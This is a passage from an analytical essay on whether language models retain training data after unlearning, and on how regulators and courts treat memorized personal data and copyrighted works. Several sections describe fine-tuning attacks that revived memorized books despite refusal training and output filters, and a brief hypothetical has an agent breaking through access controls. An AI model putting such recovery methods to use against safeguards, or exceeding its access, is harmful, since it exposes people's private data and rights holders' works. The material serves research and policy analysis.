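Cybersecurity knowledge comes from thousands of documents, so these models may have retained more than a model that saw one patient's row. But a single fact can also leave a lasting trace. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another until it could no longer answer any question about some of the earlier ones. Where the model had learned these forgotten facts from repeated statements, the statements kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. If an identifier whose loss had fallen from 29.9 bits to 2 kept the same share of its gain, its loss would rise only to about 10.7 bits,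 and an attacker would need roughly 1,100 queries for an even chance of seeing it.

### What further training brings back

Anyone who can train the model can test more directly whether the information is gone. In 2024, according to 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The attack failed on one set of facts, random pairs of names and birthdays, after the researchers corrected an error in that set. This set is the closest in their work to the clinic's identifiers, so random details learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

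Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten facts even when the training text contains none of them. Che and colleagues cite studies in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public text restored forgotten passages word for word. The size of the effect depends on the unlearning method and the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining raised Zephyr's accuracy by 28 percentage points after the unlearning method RMU had cut it to near chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three models that unlearning had damaged most recovered about one point at most. Models that unlearning had barely changed also recovered almost nothing, because they had little to recover. An auditor therefore can't take low recovery as evidence of removal without checking that the unlearning method worked and that the model is still usable.

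The largest demonstration that fine-tuning can revive recall involved commercial models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse to print long passages of copyrighted books. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them to expand plot summaries into full text. In the main experiment, they used training text only from novels by Haruki Murakami, then gave the models plot summaries of other authors' books and sampled 100 answers for each.

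The researchers measured the share of a book's words that appeared in a model's answers in matching stretches of at least five words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% across 81 books, with no stretch longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on other authors' books. More than three-quarters of the matching words were in stretches of five to nine words, which are weak evidence on their own, but some stretches exceeded 460 words. GPT-4o's answers reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words.

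Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning on text that was almost certainly in the models' original training data, such as Woolf's, made other memorized text accessible again, rather than simply teaching the models a new task.

Nobody had tried to make the models unlearn these books. The developers had trained them to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and the experiment showed that this training did not remove the memorized text. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public from both before and after its chat training. Coverage of the tested books reached 92% in the base model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after chat training, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. A company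 that relies on refusals should therefore expect any later fine-tuning to weaken them.

### Methods built to resist recovery

Researchers have responded with methods designed to withstand these attacks. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) identify the internal patterns that many texts share and remove them from the unlearning update, so that it changes only what is specific to the unwanted facts. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a method that uses checkpoints saved during training to work out what to undo. The method remained effective even with checkpoints from very early in training, so a company might not need to have saved many.

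Some newer methods still fall well short of matching a retrained model. *Cascade* (2026) aims specifically to make facts harder to recover. In one of its TOFU tests, the original model gave the forgotten answers a probability of 0.98, the retrained model 0.10 and the treated model 0.42. But the treated model's replies overlapped with the right answers far less than the retrained model's did, at 0.03 against 0.37. Auditors who have the probabilities should look at both measures, because the replies alone suggest that the treated model had forgotten more than a model that never saw the data, while the probabilities show that it had forgotten much less.

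There is also no agreed way to test such claims. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that TOFU, MUSE and similar benchmarks use fixed questions, while a determined attacker would study the unlearning method and design an attack for it. Passing these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model can resist such an attacker.

If the company repeats the fine-tuning run, it could also guard against other mistakes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues add a penalty during training on any token that the model predicts much better than a reference model trained on other records. On clinical cases with patient identifiers, this brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model and made the model only slightly less useful. The penalty works without a list of sensitive details, so it could protect a file that nobody knew was in the folder.

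### Certified removal

For simple models, a company can remove a record and prove how little remains. Suppose training finds the single set of weights with the lowest total loss. After deleting one record, the company can move the weights close to the new lowest point in one step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × g

Here *g* is the gradient of the deleted record's loss, and *H* is a table that describes how the loss on the remaining records curves in every direction. For example, a model might predict everyone's age with one number, the average. For people aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, that number is 40. If the loss is half the squared error, deleting the 60-year-old gives *g* = 40 − 60 = −20 and *H* = 4, so the new value is 40 − 20/4 = 35, the exact average of the remaining four ages.

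For a model such as logistic regression, which clinics often use to predict yes-or-no outcomes, the step produces a model close to the one retraining would produce, and random noise added during training can hide the remaining difference. The company can then guarantee that nobody can reliably tell the result from a retrained model, a guarantee that takes much the same form as differential privacy.

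The guarantee doesn't extend to large language models. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 64 quintillion entries, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the approach impractical for that reason. Even if someone could do the calculation, the proof wouldn't apply, because the loss of such a model has no single lowest point for the step to move toward.

### Hosted models and open weights

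Defenders of approximate unlearning reply that most people can only send queries to a model and can't round its weights or retrain it. How much this helps depends on what the provider allows:

| Way of recovering data | Hosted, queries only | Hosted, customers may fine-tune | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent prompting | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Further training | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
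| Rounding the weights | Only if the provider does it | Only if the provider does it | Possible |
| Resetting neurons | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| Switching off the output filter | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |

The argument is strongest for a hosted model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune. An output filter and a limit on queries add real protection in that case, and the company can withdraw the old version. But Gupta and colleagues used only prompts, so the company still has to test whether persistent questioning can extract the data.

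Customers can fine-tune some hosted models too. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through services the providers offered. Gemini's output filter still blocked some passages after fine-tuning, which shows the advantage of a check outside the weights.

The argument fails for models with open weights, because anyone can run the model without its filter and train it privately. Anyone who downloaded the earlier version can also keep using it instead of the corrected one. Certified removal and full retraining produce a clean new model, but they also leave the old copies unchanged.

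### Making the secret worthless

Some remedies work regardless of what the model retains. The owner of a leaked password or access key can revoke it without auditing the model or needing the developer's cooperation. Revoking the Brazilian lender's key would have made every copy useless, including any in the weights of a model that had memorized it. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could replace any credentials within the agent's reach without waiting for OpenAI to determine what the agent had obtained.

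The owner should revoke the key before investigating, since the investigation may take months. Revocation doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with the key, so the owner also has to check the access logs and change any leaked password wherever else people reused it. The working credentials that Ayrey found in public datasets show that owners often fail to revoke leaked keys, probably because many don't know about the leak.

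The clinic can similarly replace its identifiers by issuing new numbers and making its appointment system reject the old ones. This also stops an attacker from using that system to check guesses. Replacing identifiers gives less complete protection than revoking a key, because an insurer with an old claim form can still ask the model about the old number.

A password is valuable only because a system accepts it, so the system's owner can make it worthless by no longer accepting it. A clinic can't do the same with a diagnosis, which is a fact about the patient. An insurer who learns the diagnosis can act on it without any system accepting it, and even if the patient recovers, it remains true that she had the disease.

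## What regulators and courts treat as contained in a model

A patient whose diagnosis was used to train a model can't change the diagnosis as she would a leaked password, so she may want the law to make the company remove it. What she can demand depends on whether the law treats the model's weights as containing her data. If it does, the company is using her data whenever it keeps the model on a server. If it doesn't, she can object to how the company trained the model and to what the model outputs about her to other people, but not to the model itself.

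### Hamburg's answer under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, who enforces the GDPR in that German state, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data.

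The argument starts from tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which reveals anything about her. The weights record only that "ller" often follows "Mü", while in other contexts "he" is more likely, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. The commissioner contrasts these fragments with things the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or their property. The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encrypted files, because no key would restore all the training data. Denmark's regulator had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by likening a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregates. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the attack on the 2010 census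 tables reconstructed individual records from aggregates.

The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted training data, but doubted that this meant the model stored personal data. Some matches between a model's output and its training data could be coincidence. Under a 2016 EU court ruling on IP addresses, a person is identifiable only by means that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, and it might break German criminal law. In the commissioner's view, the $200 price of the attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the experts or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The paper sets membership inference aside because it shows only that a record was probably used in training.

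The token argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a nine-digit identifier. The identifier splits into fragments that mean nothing alone, yet a model can memorize and output the whole number. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on who is attacking. An attacker who can try numbers in the clinic's appointment system can find out which are real without the training data.

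### The European board's answer

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's regulator had asked for the opinion because the national authorities had no common view. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

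A model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance, for every person in the training data, of extracting their data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. The regulator has to consider all the means of obtaining the data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the technology available. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more of them than a model that only employees can access.

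The EDPB cites the same paragraph of the 2016 ruling for the word "insignificant" that Hamburg relied on. Hamburg applied that paragraph to language models as a class, whereas the EDPB wants regulators to apply it to one model at a time. The EDPB's approach fits the experiments better, in which extraction rates varied enormously between models and between texts.

One identifiable person is enough to stop a whole model from counting as anonymous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), the law firm Clyde & Co gives the example of a public figure who is easier to identify than everyone else in the data.

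The EDPB doesn't say how low a probability must be to count as "insignificant". A company could therefore call the risk to each patient in the clinic's file insignificant even when an attacker is likely to extract at least one identifier. Suppose the model's loss on each identifier is 20 bits. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries about one patient has about a 0.1% chance of seeing her identifier. If the attacker does this for all 1,000 patients, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing at least one identifier is about 61%.

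The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details it memorized, and that the prompt is the key to them. Whether the data counts as personal then depends on how likely somebody is to use that prompt in a given application. On this view, the clinic's model might contain personal data for an insurer who has a patient's identifier, but not for a neighbour who knows only her name. Hamburg's objection that no key restores all the training data doesn't defeat this view, because the patient is concerned about her own row of the data.

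Not all German regulators share Hamburg's view either. When the federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), announced a public consultation on AI models, it stated that the models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

### Songs in Munich

In copyright cases, courts consider whether a model contains a copy of a work, which is close to the question extraction researchers study. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and songwriters. The two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the song lyrics in dispute. According to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, ChatGPT's models reproduced the lyrics even when simply asked for the refrain of a named song. The court concluded that the models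 had memorized the lyrics because they were too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had to point to specific data inside the model, but the Munich Regional Court disagreed. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model could produce the lyrics in recognisable form, even though they existed only as probabilities spread over many weights. German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to assembling training material but not to what the model memorised.

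The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned the melodies and arrangements of six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns and that GEMA had obtained the similar outputs through complex prompting. *GEMA v Suno* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, reports that the court rejected both arguments. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' newsletter The Freelance, reports that the court also compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Such a file counts as a copy even though it discards detail, which answers Hamburg's point that nobody can fully restore the training data.

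GEMA's evidence would have been stronger with a control. The *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) records that its staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop", but nothing about the melody. They submitted the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly, though it maintained that others infringed too. If only 1% of outputs had resembled a song, 176 attempts would still have had an 83% chance of producing at least one that did. A long melody is unlikely to be matched by chance, so the court's conclusion is probably right. But the share of outputs that matched would have been more informative than the best match, as would a control test using songs released after training.

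### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' claim against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the model did not store any of Getty's works. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

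The two courts disagree less than this suggests, because Getty and GEMA made different arguments. Stability AI had trained its model abroad, so the dispute was about bringing it into the UK. Getty contended that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). This argument depended on how the model was made, so it could succeed even if nobody could extract a photograph from the model. The judge rejected it because she thought an infringing copy had to contain a copy. *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, an article in Managing IP, therefore reads the ruling as covering imported models that don't store copies.

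Image models can retain some of their training images. In 2023, Carlini and other researchers recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, mostly pictures that had appeared many times in its training data. A photographer with such evidence would have a stronger case than Getty had.

None of these answers is settled. Both Munich judgments are from a court of first instance, the OpenAI case is under appeal, and Suno could still appeal when Bristows wrote. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the English judge allowed Getty to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was "both novel and important". *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear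 the appeal in 2026.

Bristows also expects the EU's highest court to address memorization in a pending case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. An adviser to the court, whose opinion isn't binding, has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, as Law360 reports in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

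### Evidence that would satisfy each test

The measures described earlier fit these legal tests unevenly:

| Authority | What somebody has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner | Personal data in what goes into or comes out of the chatbot | Ordinary and hostile questions, with the filters switched on |
| EDPB | An insignificant chance of obtaining any person's data | Training logs, private training with a small ε for each person, the loss on each record |
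| Munich court | Recognisable output from simple prompts that coincidence can't explain | Extraction, with unseen works as a control |
| English High Court | A copy stored in the weights | Probably extraction, though Getty's case didn't depend on it |

The burden of proof matters as much as the measure. In Munich, GEMA had to show that the works were in the model, so a lower bound on what the model retained was enough. Under the EDPB's test, the company has to show that personal data can't realistically be obtained, which calls for something close to an upper bound. The EDPB notes that a model which withstands known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks. It therefore asks regulators to look also at how the company chose and filtered its data, whether it used differential privacy, who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to weights. If the paperwork doesn't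 support the claim of anonymity, a regulator can find, without extracting any data from the model, that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The authorities also disagree about membership inference. Hamburg considers it irrelevant to storage, while the EDPB lists it among the attacks a company should test against. The EDPB's approach suits the clinic better, because a patient's presence in its file is itself confidential, and a privacy guarantee can protect her identifier without hiding her presence.

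The diagnosis is hard to assess from outputs alone. A model can be right about most patients by guessing, and the EDPB notes that a model can also yield inaccurate personal data. A regulator would need the census statisticians' baseline to tell whether the model guessed the patient's diagnosis or learned it from her record.

### American orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, bases its orders on how a company obtained the data it used to build a model, and has mostly avoided the question of what the model's weights contain. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, already covered algorithms derived from that data.

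The best-known order came in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and had used customers' photos to develop its face recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete deactivated users' photos and videos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

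The agency obtained similar terms in later cases. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023, the doorbell company Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete face recognition models built on photographs of shoppers.

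Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had the usual duties to keep records and report to the agency. The order didn't call for a technical test of a corrected model because the models were to be deleted. When a company deletes a model, the regulator doesn't have to judge whether unlearning worked, but it still has to trust the company not to have kept a copy.

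The relevant evidence for an order like this is the training log. The FTC didn't need to show that Everalbum's models could reproduce a face, only that the company had used the photos to develop them. By that standard, the clinic would have a case once the logs confirmed that the model was trained on its file, even if every extraction attack failed. But the models in these cases were built largely for one purpose, and deleting a general-purpose model that millions of people use would be a much larger step.

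### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can require a company to erase their personal data if the company processed it unlawfully, among other grounds. There are exceptions, such as when the company needs the data to defend a legal claim. The right to erasure clearly covers the clinic's folder and any saved conversations that quote it. Whether it also covers the weights depends on which regulator is right about what a model contains.

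The Hamburg Commissioner holds that a request can concern only the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The company would have to stop the chatbot from revealing the patient's diagnosis, perhaps with a filter, but could leave the weights unchanged. On this view, a buyer could also use the model lawfully even if the company had trained it unlawfully. The commissioner nonetheless advises anyone running a model to install filters against extraction, which implicitly acknowledges that extraction is a practical risk.

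Under the EDPB's opinion, a model that isn't anonymous contains personal data that the patient may ask the company to erase, and a regulator can order the erasure without waiting for her request. It can also impose a fine, limit the use of the data for a time or have part of the dataset erased. Where that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate. The regulator may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, the technical and financial feasibility, and the company's option to retrain instead.

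The EDPB lists additional safeguards such as output filters and techniques that try to remove or suppress data after training, but it doesn't say that these satisfy a request for erasure. Further training often revives suppressed text, so a regulator that accepted unlearning as erasure would need to test the model both before and after fine-tuning it and rounding its weights.

If the company makes the model anonymous, the earlier breach needn't make its later use unlawful, which gives the company a reason to retrain. A business that acquires a model that still holds personal data must check for itself, among other things, whether the data came from a breach. A company that bought the clinic's model after the mistake became public therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying it didn't know.

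European regulators appear to have described these powers more often than they have used them on language models. Decisions from 2025 or 2026 ordering a developer to retrain a language model or make it unlearn a person's data are hard to find. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on data about users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. The data had been transferred without the users' consent. Like the American cases, this one concerned a narrow model.

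The closest European order is the Munich Regional Court's copyright injunction against Suno. It bars the company from reproducing the songs in Germany by storing them in a model's parameters, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order doesn't prescribe a method of compliance. A filter on the outputs would leave the parameters unchanged, and GEMA had argued that Suno's existing safeguards failed for this reason. Retraining without the songs would comply if no copies or close imitations remained in the data. Moving the model to servers abroad wouldn't be enough, because the order also bars Suno from offering it in Germany.

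### Trade secrets

Some confidential data, such as a manufacturing process or a list of customers' prices, isn't about a person. In the EU and the United States, information is a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret, its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and people in the field don't generally know it and can't readily obtain it.

The definition suggests that a secret can survive training, though one could argue that it is lost because the owner no longer controls it and can't get it back. A process doesn't become generally known just because a model's weights on a company's private servers contain it. A California appeals court held in 2004, in a dispute over DVD-copying software, that even posting a secret online doesn't necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure, brief or otherwise limited. A secret that an attacker could extract only with millions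 of queries is arguably still a secret. But if any customer can get it by asking an obvious question, it has become readily obtainable, and the owner may then be unable to stop competitors who learned it innocently.

How the data got into the model also matters. If an agent broke through a company's access controls, the company can argue that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the data secret. That argument is harder to make if an employee pasted the data into a consumer chatbot with training switched on, whether or not the model memorized any of it. Logs and account settings would be better evidence on this point than any test of the model's weights.

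An auditor can estimate how many queries it would take to extract a confidential process from a model, but should test for paraphrases as well as exact wording, because a paraphrase is as useful to a competitor as the original document. The auditor should ask the model about the substance of the process and compare its answers with those of a reference model that was not trained on the document. This comparison helps identify methods that any competent engineer would suggest, which were never much of a secret. The owner also has to be careful during the audit, since queries sent to an outside provider may disclose the secret again.

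### Whether deletion is proportionate

Developers can make a good case against deleting a general-purpose model over a few stray records. The clinic's 1,000 rows would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens. Deletion would disrupt everyone who relies on the model, including hospitals, and repeating the pretraining would be very expensive, all to remove data that no known attack might be able to extract. The EDPB's factors of feasibility and volume favour the developer here. If any accidental record could force a company to delete its main product, the company would also have a strong reason not to search its logs carefully or disclose what it found.

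The opposing argument is that lenient remedies weaken the incentive to keep confidential data out of training. When the FTC settled with Everalbum, Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms that derived much of their value from "ill-gotten data". If the worst outcome is a filter that costs $50,000, a company has little reason to spend $1 million on excluding confidential files. Even a $1 million penalty wouldn't be enough if regulators discovered only one case in ten, since the expected cost would then be $100,000. Many of the people whose records leaked never chose to deal with the developer, so they can't correct this by taking their business elsewhere.

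This is a strong argument for a large penalty, but the penalty needn't be deletion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would outweigh the savings from careless filtering at any large developer. But a fine doesn't remove the patient's diagnosis from the weights, so the regulator has to decide separately how to protect her.

That decision is easy for the clinic, because repeating the fine-tuning run without the file would cost the company little, and an order to do so would be hard to call disproportionate. If a record is scattered through the pretraining data, a regulator could immediately require filters and query limits, and order the company to exclude the data from its next full training run by a fixed date. This approach works only while the weights stay private, but the deadline is realistic because developers replace their models often.
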